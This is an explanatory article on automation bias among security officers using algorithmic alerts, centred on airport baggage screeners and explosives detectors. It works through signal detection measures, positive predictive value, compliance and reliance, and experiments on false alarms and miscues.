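# Automation bias when officers act on algorithmic alerts

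## What officers decide, what the alert tells them, and how deference is measured

Automation bias is the use of an automated output in place of one's own search and judgement, so that the system's errors become the person's errors. Psychologists working with NASA named it in the 1990s while studying how people fly with computerised aids. Researchers have since looked for it in medicine, process control and security work, where officers often have machine output to hand when they decide. An explosives detector draws a frame on the X-ray image of a bag, a customs program attaches a risk score to a consignment, and a face-recognition system proposes a match. These are all alerts, meaning outputs that indicate to an officer that a case may need action.

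Officers can defer to an alert system too much or too little. The same officers can do both, so testing only for excessive deference would miss one of the two errors. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested professional airport screeners on a simulated checkpoint task. Those who worked on the harder images ignored many of the system's alarms and missed many bombs. They also missed most of the explosives that the system had failed to flag.

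### From X-ray image to secondary search

Screeners inspect X-ray images of cabin bags, and modern equipment shows each bag from more than one angle. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, describe the task as a visual search followed by a decision about whether the bag is harmless or might hold a prohibited item, all within seconds. Either step can fail separately. A screener may never look at the right spot, or may look straight at the object and mistake it for something else.

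Several countries have added explosives detection systems for cabin baggage, which mark the areas of an image that might contain explosive material. The mark draws the screener's eye to one place and also counts as evidence about what lies there. The screener inspects the marked area and decides whether the alarm is correct, which is called on-screen alarm resolution. If the screener dismisses the alarm and sees nothing else wrong, the bag goes back to the passenger. Otherwise it goes to secondary search, where another screener tests it for traces of explosives or opens it by hand (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*). The alternative is an automated decision, in which every alarmed bag goes directly to secondary search and the first screener cannot dismiss the alarm.

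The alert systems look only for explosives, but the screener must also find guns and knives, so an unmarked image gives the screener some information about explosives but none about those other weapons. An alarm can also mark a harmless area while the real threat is elsewhere in the image, which is called a miscue. Errors are not rare. Huegli and colleagues give hit rates of 75–90% and false-alarm rates of 6–20% for the multi-view equipment that meets the stricter European standard.

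A customs risk score reaches the officer earlier and with less supporting information. A program typically calculates it before anyone has opened the consignment, using data such as the declared goods, the route and the importer's record. The score has no frame showing the officer where to look, so the officer can test it only by checking the documents or ordering an examination. It becomes an alert only if it exceeds a threshold that somebody chose. Consignments below the threshold mostly go through unopened, so the authority seldom learns what it missed.

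A face match gives the officer two pictures to compare. At a passport gate, the system compares a traveller with the photograph in one document. In a police search, it may compare one image with a large collection and return the most similar faces, and the person sought may not be in the collection. Because the software has already picked out faces that resemble each other, a wrong candidate will tend to look plausible, so the officer's comparison is less independent than it seems. A false alarm on a bag leads to a few minutes of searching, but a wrong match can lead police to stop the wrong person.

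### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

A yes-or-no judgement about a bag has four possible outcomes. If the bag contains a prohibited item, "threat" is a hit and "harmless" is a miss. If it does not, "threat" is a false alarm and "harmless" is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of threat bags judged "threat", and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags judged "threat". Both rates can be calculated for the software, the officer, or the two working together, so it helps to check which of them a published figure describes.

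Neither rate means much without the other. A screener who sent every bag to secondary search would have a hit rate of 100%, and a false-alarm rate of 100% as well. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating how well an observer tells threats from harmless cases from how ready the observer is to respond "threat". It assumes that each image leaves the observer with some amount of evidence, that threat images leave more of it on average, and that the two distributions overlap. The observer sets a cut-off and responds "threat" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Two formulas follow, where H is the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate:

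d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is zero when the observer misses threats and raises false alarms at equal rates. The observer requires more evidence to respond "threat" when c is positive and less when it is negative.

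A detector that alarms on 90% of threats and 5% of harmless bags has a d′ of 2.93 and a criterion of 0.18. If engineers lower the threshold until it catches 97% of threats, and d′ stays the same, the false-alarm rate rises to about 15% and the criterion drops to −0.42. The detector is no better at distinguishing threats from harmless bags; it catches seven more of every hundred threats because it alarms more readily, which also makes it stop about ten more of every hundred harmless bags.

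The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence from threat images and the evidence from harmless images are equally spread out, which seems to be false in baggage screening. In 2019 Sterchi and colleagues reanalysed data from 31 professional screeners who had been told either to decide as usual or to respond "threat" more readily. d′ was lower under the second instruction, though that instruction gave no reason to expect a change in the screeners' ability. The evidence from threat images may be more spread out because prohibited items vary a good deal in difficulty. Confidence ratings from another 124 security officers also supported the conclusion that the spreads are unequal.

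In data of this kind z(H) rises by only 0.5 to 0.6 for each unit that z(FA) rises. At a slope of 0.6, an officer whose false-alarm rate goes from 5% to 15% loses about 0.24 of d′ through the change of criterion alone. The paper therefore recommends reporting a second measure next to d′, with the slope s built in and set at 0.5:

dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

When s = 1, this equals d′. The correction matters for research on alerts because an alarm may well change how readily people stop bags. If d′ falls after a detector is introduced, it could mean that officers discriminate less well, or only that they stop more bags.

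### Why nearly every alarm can be false

The probability that an alarm is true depends not only on the detector's sensitivity and criterion but also on prevalence, the share of all cases that contain a real threat. Suppose that 100 bags out of 100,000 hold a prohibited item, and that a detector has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. It alarms on 90 of the 100 bags that hold a prohibited item and on 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless bags. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, is therefore 90 ÷ 5,085, or about 1.8%.

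The same detector correctly classifies 94,995 of the 100,000 bags, or 95%. This percentage differs from the PPV because the two have different denominators. Accuracy counts every bag, and nearly all of them are harmless bags that the detector correctly leaves alone. PPV counts only the bags that set off an alarm. Harmless bags outnumber threats by 999 to 1, so false alarms on 5% of the harmless bags far outnumber correct alarms on 90% of the threats. Accuracy is close to useless as a measure for rare threats, because a detector that never alarmed would be right 99.9% of the time.

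In general, with prevalence p:

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)FA]

The same detector would have a PPV of 15% if one bag in a hundred held a threat, and of 95% if every second bag did. At 0.1% prevalence and constant d′, raising its threshold to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% lowers the hit rate to about 73%, and 93% of the alarms are still false. Huegli and colleagues note that designers usually prefer a low threshold because they want to catch more targets. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* notes more generally that a low base rate drives false alarms up further when designers also insist on few misses.

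Such an alarm is still useful. The chance that a given bag holds a threat is 1 in 1,000 before the alarm and about 1 in 57 after it. The alarmed bags are 5% of the total and contain 90% of the threats. A screener who dismisses alarms out of habit will be right more than 98% of the time but will let through 90 prohibited items that the machine had detected. Because dismissing an alarm is usually right, people who see many false alarms come to ignore true ones too, which is called the cry-wolf effect.

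Experience does little to correct the habit. A screener who looked at 1,000 of these bags would see about 51 alarms, of which, on average, fewer than one would be true. Real threats are so rare that without artificial ones, screeners would get little feedback on how well they detect threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Many airports provide some feedback through threat image projection, which inserts stored pictures of threats into live X-ray images. Together with covert tests, this raises the share of screened bags that show a threat to about 2–4%, according to Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger.

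Prevalence also affects how well laboratory results apply to real checkpoints. In the 2022 experiment, explosives were present in 4.2% of the images, and the detector had a 75% hit rate and a 9% false-alarm rate, which gives a PPV of about 27%. The 2025 experiment, also with professional screeners, gave each group 48 true alarms and 32 false ones, a PPV of 60%. If real checkpoints resemble the 100,000-bag example, participants in both studies had far more reason to believe an alarm than screeners have on the job.

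### Compliance and reliance

The usual measures of deference come from a laboratory task unrelated to security. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, had students judge a visual signal in a simulated production plant with the help of a warning light, which was informative for only some of them. The students only partly adjusted to how informative the warning was. They kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment, and found them particularly hard to ignore when the display merged the warning with the information they were judging. Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance.

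Compliance is how often an officer agrees when the system indicates a threat, and reliance is how often the officer agrees when it indicates none. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, a baggage experiment with 120 psychology students, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2020) calculated compliance as the share of images with an alarm that participants judged a threat, and reliance as the share of images without an alarm that they judged harmless.

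Compliance and reliance should be measured separately because different machine errors affect them. False alarms reduce compliance. When Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) varied the reliability of a detector for 122 professional screeners, compliance depended on the detector's positive predictive value (PPV). Reliance grows when the system rarely misses anything, because people then stop looking for what it might have missed. A single "trust" score would average the two and could stay the same while both changed.

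Neither figure is a mark for good work. In the 100,000-bag example, a perfect officer would confirm the 90 true alarms and dismiss the 4,995 false ones, and would have a compliance rate of 1.8%. An officer who obeyed every alarm would score 100%. Reliance is even less telling. The detector does not alarm on 94,915 bags, and 10 of these hold a threat. The officer who finds all ten has a reliance of 99.99%, and the officer who finds none has 100%. At realistic prevalence, then, the whole difference between full vigilance and none disappears in the rounding. To learn anything, one has to split the cases by whether the system was right:

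| System output and truth | Officer agrees with the system | Officer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, threat present | Hit | Miss, after dismissing a true alert |
| Alarm, no threat | Commission error | Correct rejection |
| No alarm, threat present | Omission error | Hit, through the officer's own search |
| No alarm, no threat | Correct rejection | False alarm, the officer's own |

Miscues do not fit this scheme well, because the alarm marks a harmless object while the threat is elsewhere in the bag. An officer who correctly judges the marked object harmless and stops searching misses the threat, but an officer who mistakes it for a threat sends the bag to secondary search, where a colleague may find the real one.

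### Omission, commission and the origin of "automation bias"

The two error names in the table come from aviation psychology. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) has "automation bias" in its subtitle. In August of that year, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues still called it a "possible" bias in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. By 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues were testing professional pilots in simulated flights and defined the bias as errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. A commission error is acting on a wrong alert, often despite visible contrary evidence.

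In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether people miss more events with an automated aid than without one. In the experiment, 80 undergraduates tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always correct. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these, and the unaided students missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and the aided students followed it an average of 3.92 times. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is a journal article that reports a similar comparison.

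The aid in the experiment did improve performance overall. The aided group responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 in the unaided group, so the bias does not show that people would do better without the machine. The students also underrated the aid, putting its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they still followed its mistakes. Excessive faith in the machine is therefore a poor explanation of what they did. They could have checked the aid against infallible instruments, but these did not help students who did not consult them. It is unclear how far these results apply to trained officers, since the participants were students using a joystick to fulfil a course requirement.

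In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Their account of disuse fits the checkpoint closely. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignored the base rate when they traded false alarms against omissions. On this account, an officer who ignores alarms is responding to a threshold that someone else chose.

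Complacency overlaps with automation bias but differs from it. The word usually refers to poor monitoring, where a person with other work to do checks the machine too seldom because it normally performs well. This can produce omission errors, but it is a less natural explanation for commission errors, which an officer can make while looking directly at the marked area. According to Skitka, people might make a commission error because they fail to look for other information, or because they notice it and discount it in favour of the machine. Only the failure to look resembles complacency. The remedies would presumably differ too, because telling officers to look again would not help those who had already seen the other information and discounted it.

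Algorithm aversion is a form of disuse. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, cite earlier work in which people relied less on algorithms after seeing them err. In their online hiring experiment with 260 participants, people who received biased scores changed more of them, although about 60% of that group did not report any bias when asked. People can evidently rely less on a system without being able to say what is wrong with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds other causes of underuse, including overconfidence in one's own ability and an initial discomfort with automation. The cry-wolf effect is more specific because it requires a history of false alarms. It is also easier to defend, since with a PPV of 1.8% it is reasonable to doubt any single alarm. The mistake is skipping the inspection because of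 that doubt.

All of these labels imply a cause, which a raw error count cannot establish. A screener who misses a knife in an unmarked bag may have relied on the absence of a mark, or may simply have overlooked the knife. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a strict test that goes back to a 2012 review: record a person's judgement, then show the system's output, and count only the cases in which wrong output overturns a correct judgement. The test isolates commission errors well but suits checkpoints badly, because the image and the mark usually arrive together and the screener has no earlier judgement to overturn. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger instead used a separate group of screeners without the detector as their baseline. Such a comparison can show how many more threats a group misses with the system than without it, but not which individual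 misses the system caused.

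## How much weight an alarm deserves and how much screeners give it

An officer who sends a harmless bag to secondary search because the detector alarmed has made a commission error, but may still have judged the case correctly. When alarms are usually right and the image is unclear, stopping the bag is the sensible choice, even though some of those bags will turn out to be harmless. The number of false alarms an officer followed can therefore show bias only when compared with the number that an officer making perfect use of the available information would follow.

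### The ideal officer

That officer knows how common threats are, whether the system alarmed, and what the image looks like. Bayes' rule combines the three, and the arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability of a threat divided by the probability of no threat. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio: how probable that evidence is if the bag holds a threat, divided by how probable it is if the bag is harmless. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

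posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log-likelihood ratio of the alarm + log-likelihood ratio of the officer's own evidence

Adding the weight of the officer's own suspicion to that of the alarm is correct only if the detector's errors and the officer's errors are independent. At a checkpoint they probably are not, because the detector and the officer work from the same X-ray image, and a harmless object that looks like explosive to the detector may well look like it to the officer. Adding both in full then counts some of the evidence twice.

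Take an aid that is right 93% of the time, on threats and on harmless bags alike. Its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.93 ÷ 0.07, or 13.3, and the natural logarithm of that is 2.59. Suppose the officer's own sensitivity, d′, is 1.5. If zero on the evidence scale lies midway between the two distributions, threat images average +0.75 and harmless ones −0.75, and an image that leaves evidence x has a log-likelihood ratio of 1.5x. When a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the ideal officer stops the bag whenever the posterior log-odds are above zero, which puts the cut-off at:

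x* = −(prior log-odds + log-likelihood ratio of the alarm) ÷ d′

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement to a recent experiment on decision aids, gives the same rule in terms of the positive predictive value (PPV): the cut-off after an alarm is log[(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] ÷ d′.

If half of all bags hold a threat, the prior log-odds are zero and the cut-off is −1.72. About 83.5% of harmless images provide evidence above this cut-off, so the ideal officer accepts about 83.5% of false alarms and 99% of true ones. This officer looks badly biased when judged by commission errors alone, even though no other way of using the same information would produce fewer errors overall.

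If 1% of bags hold a threat, the prior log-odds are −4.60 and the cut-off rises to +1.34. The ideal officer now accepts only about 2% of false alarms and about 28% of true ones. Out of 10,000 bags, 100 hold a threat, and the aid alarms on 93 of them and on 693 harmless bags. An officer who obeyed every alarm would make 700 errors, nearly all of them unnecessary searches, and an officer who never stopped a bag would make 100. The ideal officer makes about 87 errors, of which 74 are missed threats.

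Nobody would run an airport on those terms, because a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary search. Let k be the number of unnecessary searches that are as bad as one miss. The ideal officer then stops a bag when the posterior odds exceed 1/k, which has the same effect as adding log k to the prior log-odds. For the same aid and officer, the results are:

| Prevalence | Searches as bad as one miss (k) | True alarms accepted | False alarms accepted |
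|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 99% | 83.5% |
| 1% | 1 | 28% | 2% |
| 1% | 10 | 83% | 29% |
| 1% | 100 | 99% | 84% |
| 1% | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

When 1% of bags hold a threat and missing one is 100 times as bad as stopping a harmless bag (k = 100), the ideal officer acts almost as if half the bags held threats and both errors were equally bad. Whether an officer who dismisses most alarms is biased therefore depends on how bad a miss is, and most experiments don't specify that.

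An officer who could learn nothing from the image should send every alarmed bag to search if k exceeds the number of false alarms per true one, which is about 55 in the 100,000-bag example. People could disagree about whether missing a pocketknife is worse than 55 searches, but missing a bomb clearly is. Bombs are also much rarer than the one threat in 1,000 bags assumed in that example. If one bag in ten million held a bomb, the same detector would raise about 556,000 false alarms for each true one. Searching those bags at five minutes each would take about 46,000 hours, which is still a small loss compared with the deaths of everyone on an airliner.

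### Aided performance against statistical models

Psychologists can avoid part of the dispute over how serious each kind of error is by comparing d′ instead of counting errors. They calculate the d′ that a person and an aid could reach together under various rules for combining their judgements, then see which rule comes closest to what people achieve. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three such experiments with 113 adults recruited at an Australian university, most of them in their early twenties.

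Participants judged whether a speckled image held more orange or more blue dots, a task unrelated to baggage screening. They did 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid, and got feedback after every trial. The experimenters told them that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they were free to disagree with it. With orange counted as the signal, participants in the first experiment had a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 14% alone, and 90% and 10% with the aid. The aid by itself would have had rates of about 93% and 7%.

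The table shows the d′ each rule would have produced minus the d′ participants reached with the aid in the first experiment. A negative number means participants did better than the rule.

| Rule | How the pair reaches a decision | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 1.06 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both sets of evidence equally | 0.97 |
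| Ideal contingent criterion | The person shifts the cut-off by the correct amount after each output | 0.75 |
| No/no | Answers "signal" unless both judge it absent | 0.52 |
| Best decides | Always follows whichever is more sensitive | 0.37 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid on 93% of trials, at random, and the person on the rest | 0.16 |
| Coin flip | Settles every disagreement at random | −0.23 |

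The ideal contingent criterion is the rule derived above for the ideal officer. The comparison with "best decides" is even less favorable to the participants, because for nearly everyone that rule means copying the aid on every trial. They would have scored better by doing that without looking at the images. The second experiment gave the same result. The third, which gave five points for a correct answer and deducted five for a wrong one, found a difference in the same direction, but it fell just short of the paper's threshold for a credible difference.

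Participants became readier to answer "signal" when the aid did so, but not by enough to get its full benefit. In the first experiment, their criterion was 1.26 lower after the aid answered "signal" than after it gave the opposite answer. The ideal rule required a difference of about 2.66, roughly twice as large. No rule in the table predicts both the sensitivity and the criterion that Bartlett and McCarley observed, so the close fit of probability matching does not prove that people follow an aid at random.

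Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) later ran the corresponding baggage experiments, reported in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*. Participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images, with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time and displayed its answer as text. Three experiments varied when the answer appeared, how sure participants could be of the target's appearance, and how common targets were. These changes hardly affected the results. Aided performance was closest to that of the coin-flip rule, in which a person who disagrees with the aid gives way half the time, and was much less efficient than with the coloured dots.

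Deferring to an aid in half of disagreements causes avoidable errors when the aid is more likely to be right. If a person is right 84% of the time, an aid is right 93% of the time and their errors are independent, the aid is right in about 72% of their disagreements. Someone who settles these cases at random will dismiss many correct outputs and also accept a good number of wrong ones, so one observer could report that they rely on the aid too little and another that they rely on it too much.

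People also fail to adjust enough when an aid improves. Bartlett's 2018 thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, describes an experiment with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Participants came closest to the ideal with the worst aid, but only because an aid that is little better than chance should be ignored. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty for 127 participants. Performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. An alarm deserves the most weight in these situations, and participants did not increase its weight enough.

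Another baggage experiment tested whether false alarms do more harm than misses, as earlier work had suggested. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, gave participants an aid whose errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses, and used a points system to make participants cautious, lenient or neutral. Participants with the miss-prone aid were quicker to report a target, but the two kinds of error showed no general difference in their effects on accuracy or response times. The aid was right 95% of the time, so participants did not face the long runs of false alarms that checkpoint screeners see. None of these studies describes its participants as professional screeners, and none establishes what happens when most alarms are false.

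### What 122 screeners did with three detectors

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on a simulated checkpoint task. (Hügli's later papers spell his name Huegli.) Aviation authorities wanted to know whether the strong cry-wolf effect found in an earlier experiment with single-view equipment would also appear with multi-view equipment, and whether fewer false alarms would help. Huegli's summary in *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, describes the three simulated detectors. The first resembled the equipment then in use. The second produced fewer false alarms but also fewer hits. The third simulated switching the standard detector on for only a quarter of the bags, which cuts its hit rate and false-alarm rate to about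 a quarter of their usual levels. The d′ values below follow from the other figures.

| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | PPV | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Low false-alarm rate | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Risk-based | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 32% |

The design separates sensitivity from PPV, which usually change together. The state-of-the-art and low-false-alarm detectors are equally sensitive but differ in PPV, whereas the state-of-the-art and risk-based detectors have the same PPV but differ widely in sensitivity. The PPVs imply that explosives were present in roughly 8–9% of the images. At that prevalence, the risk-based detector is right on about 89% of images and the state-of-the-art detector on only about 80%, even though the risk-based detector misses almost four in five explosives. Ranking the two by accuracy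 would therefore be misleading, so Hügli and colleagues recommend describing reliability by d′ and PPV rather than by accuracy alone.

How much the detectors helped depended on their d′ and on how well screeners did without them. Screeners were confident about the easier explosive targets and found 79–88% of them whichever detector they had, including the one that flagged only 21%. They relied on their own eyes for these, and an alarm added little. They were less confident about the difficult targets, where the two detectors with the higher d′ raised detection considerably.

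The gain could have been larger, but screeners with the state-of-the-art detector ignored about half of its true alarms on difficult targets, clearing the bags even though a red frame marked the explosive. On these targets, screeners using either this detector or the low-false-alarm detector found fewer explosives than the detector flagged by itself.

This is the cry-wolf effect, which the psychologist Breznitz described in a 1983 book on false alarms. Screeners seem to respond to the share of alarms that are true, and much less to the number of false alarms they have had to clear, although the usual account blames that number. Of the three detectors, the state-of-the-art one raised false alarms on four times as many harmless bags as the risk-based one, yet compliance was nearly the same, at 28% and 32%. Compliance rose to 48% only for the detector with the higher PPV.

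In all three groups the compliance rate is also close to the PPV. People who can see only the alarm, and none of the underlying evidence, often respond to about the same share of alarms as are true. With a PPV of 0.3, someone who did this would be right about 58% of the time, whereas someone who ignored every alarm would be right 70% of the time. But the match does not show that the screeners did this, because a perfect officer's compliance rate would also equal the PPV. The screeners were somewhere between these two cases, since CASRA reports that they accepted a larger share of the true alarms than of the false ones and so did not ignore alarms at random.

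Screeners dismissed most of the false alarms, so all three groups sent similar shares of harmless bags to secondary search, only slightly more than screeners without a detector. A checkpoint could not cope with searching 20% of all bags, according to CASRA, and officers prevent that by resolving alarms on the screen. However, screeners also dismissed half the true alarms on difficult targets.

The "half" alone does not show whether screeners dismissed too many true alarms. Suppose that d′ for difficult targets is 1 and the PPV is 0.3. If a miss were only as bad as an unnecessary search, the ideal officer would accept just 36% of true alarms, fewer than the screeners did. If a miss were ten times as bad, the ideal officer would accept about 97%. Hügli and colleagues advise giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond whenever the PPV is below 0.5, and the newsletter specifies that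 they should send every alarmed bag to secondary search. Screeners start to dismiss most alarms at a PPV of around 0.5, but at a k of 10 an alarm is worth following until the PPV falls to about 0.09.

### What the screeners' choices imply about the cost of a miss

The follow-up by Huegli and colleagues provides the data to calculate that loss. They tested 98 professional screeners in 2022, 47 of them with less than a year's experience. One group had no detector, and two groups had the same detector but images of different difficulty. The experimenters told the groups with a detector its hit and false-alarm rates, and all screeners completed 56 practice trials with feedback. In the main test, each screener with a detector saw 384 images and 46 alarms, 12 of them true.

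Screeners who saw easier images accepted 58% of the true alarms and 13% of the false ones, while those who saw harder images accepted 46% and 8%. Both groups saw 12 true alarms and 34 false ones, so exposure to false alarms cannot explain why the group with harder images ignored more true ones. Huegli and colleagues suggest that these screeners had trouble recognising true alarms.

The reported shares only partly support that explanation. Harder images probably made screeners somewhat worse at telling true alarms from false ones, as well as more reluctant to stop a bag. Among alarmed images, d′ is about 1.3 in both groups, which suggests no loss of ability, but dₐ, which allows for unequal spreads of evidence, falls from 0.97 to 0.76. Greater reluctance is the wrong response to a harder image, since an officer who can see less has more reason to give weight to the machine.

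If the screeners with easier images had obeyed every alarm, each would have caught about five more bombs and made about 30 more unnecessary searches, or roughly six unnecessary searches per additional bomb. With harder images, it would have been about five.

Solving the ideal rule for k, the number of times worse it is to miss a bomb than to make one unnecessary search, gives the value at which the screeners' choices would have been correct. With 34 false alarms to 12 true ones, that value was about 1.5 for the group with easier images and about 1.1 for the group with harder images. Both estimates assume equal spreads of evidence, but allowing for unequal spreads raises them only to between about 2 and 3. With a k of 10, which is still very low for a bomb, the ideal officer would have accepted about 95% of the true alarms and just over 60% of the false ones.

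Part of this has innocent explanations. A missed bomb in a simulation harms nobody, and the experiment set no explicit penalty for either error, so the screeners may have aimed simply to be right as often as possible. By that standard, the group with harder images was close to ideal, and the group with easier images followed alarms slightly too often. Screeners may also have brought their expectations from work. According to CASRA, explosives, nearly all of them simulated, appear in only 1–2% of the images that screeners see on duty, compared with 4.2% in the experiment. If the screeners judged the alarms by a prevalence of 1.5%, the implied ratios are still only about 4 and 3.

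Another comparison does not depend on costs or prevalence at all. Both shift the ideal cut-off by the same amount whether or not the system has alarmed, so they cancel when one subtracts one cut-off from the other. What remains is the information in the alarm itself:

distance between cut-offs = (log-likelihood ratio of an alarm − log-likelihood ratio of no alarm) ÷ d′

For a detector with a 75% hit rate and a 9% false-alarm rate, and a screener with a d′ of about 1.2, the screener's criteria with and without an alarm should be close to three standard deviations apart. The screeners with easier images stopped 13% of harmless items with an alarm and 9% without one. Together with their hit rates, this puts their criteria only about 0.3 standard deviations apart. With harder images, the distance was about 0.6. These estimates are rough because screeners who stopped an item without an alarm may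 have suspected a gun or knife rather than an explosive, but this is unlikely to explain why the distances were so far below three.

The screeners' own answers do not support loss of trust, the natural explanation for a cry-wolf effect. After the test, 59 of them completed a 12-item questionnaire about how much they trusted the detector. Their scores did not correlate significantly with compliance, whether on all alarms, on true ones or on false ones, so such a survey would have done little to help a manager identify who ignores alarms.

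On this evidence, professional screeners give explosives alarms too little weight when the target is hard to see, most alarms are false, and a miss is much worse than a search. Higher PPV raises compliance, and the underweighting does little harm on easy targets because screeners find most of those without help. Neither experiment shows screeners accepting alarms blindly. In the 2022 experiment, they dismissed 87% of the false alarms on easier images and 92% on harder ones. Their handling of alarms would be too trusting only if k were close to 1, meaning that missing a bomb was about as bad as searching one bag, and no airport authority weighs the two that way.

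## What officers miss when the system is silent or marks the wrong place

Screeners also make omission errors, in which they miss threats that no alarm marked. A screener may search an image less thoroughly because it has no alarm. Or, after a miscue, the screener may clear the harmless object the alarm marked and move on to the next bag without checking the rest of the image.

### When no alarm comes

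The absence of an alarm is evidence, and officers should use it. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, each screener saw 338 images without an alarm. Only four of these, about one in 85, contained an explosive, compared with one in 24 of all images. It was reasonable to want stronger evidence before stopping one of these bags for explosives, and Huegli and colleagues call the screeners' high reliance rational.

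Even so, screeners with easier images missed 60% of the explosives that the detector had not flagged, and those with harder images missed 82%. Huegli and colleagues conclude that the screeners relied on the detector too much. But both percentages are based on four images per screener, and the paper does not report how often screeners without a detector missed the same explosives. Some of these may have been explosives that hardly anyone would have found.

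It is also unclear whether the screeners with harder images had become more reluctant to stop a bag or could not see the explosives. They stopped 3% of the harmless images that had no alarm, compared with 9% for the screeners with easier images. If the evidence from threats and from harmless bags is equally spread out, d′ on unmarked images was about 1.1 with easier images and 1.0 with harder ones, while the criterion rose from 0.8 to 1.4, which would make reluctance the main cause. But dₐ, which allows for unequal spreads, falls from about 0.5 to almost zero, which would mean that the screeners with harder images could barely tell these explosives from harmless objects. In that case, telling them to rely less on the detector would mostly have led to more searches of harmless bags.

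Guns and knives offer a better test of whether screeners search less when no alarm comes. The detector detected only explosives and never marked an image with a gun or knife in it. If screeners with the detector only glanced at unmarked images, they should have missed more of these weapons than screeners without it. Huegli and colleagues found that they did not. The screeners apparently kept searching unmarked images and, if they discounted anything there, discounted only signs of explosives. But guns and knives were fairly easy to find in this experiment, so screeners might have found them even if they stopped searching too early.

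### When the alarm marks the wrong place

A coloured frame on an X-ray image draws attention even when it is in the wrong place. Basic research on visual search shows that such conspicuous cues make people less likely to detect targets elsewhere, especially when the search is difficult. Other research shows that people who have found one target often miss another in the same image, especially one that looks different from the first. A screener who has just dealt with a marked object may likewise feel that the search is finished.

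Huegli and colleagues tested this on professional screeners in an experiment published in 2025. They recruited 112 at an international airport and analysed results from 99, excluding those who detected unusually few threats or did not finish. Each screener judged 534 colour images, with at most 15 seconds for each, and had to click on the suspicious object before rejecting a bag. Explosives appeared in 12% of the images, and guns and knives in 6% each. The simulated detector marked 48 of the 64 explosives, a hit rate of 75%, and raised 32 wrong alarms, a false-alarm rate of 7%.

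The three groups differed only in where the wrong alarms fell:

| Group | Wrong alarms on harmless bags | Wrong alarms on bags with a gun | Wrong alarms on bags with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscue-prone | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Multiple failures | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The experimenters told all three groups the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate in advance. They also warned that an alarm could mark the wrong place while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the image, but did not say how often this happened. Each screener then did 66 practice trials with feedback, using a detector that made the same kinds of error as in the main test.

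Screeners who encountered miscues found fewer knives. The gap between the groups was about 8 percentage points, which Huegli and colleagues consider substantial for security even though the effect is statistically small. Miscues had less effect on the detection of guns, which are larger and vary less in shape. Only the multiple-failures group found significantly fewer guns than the false-alarm-prone group.

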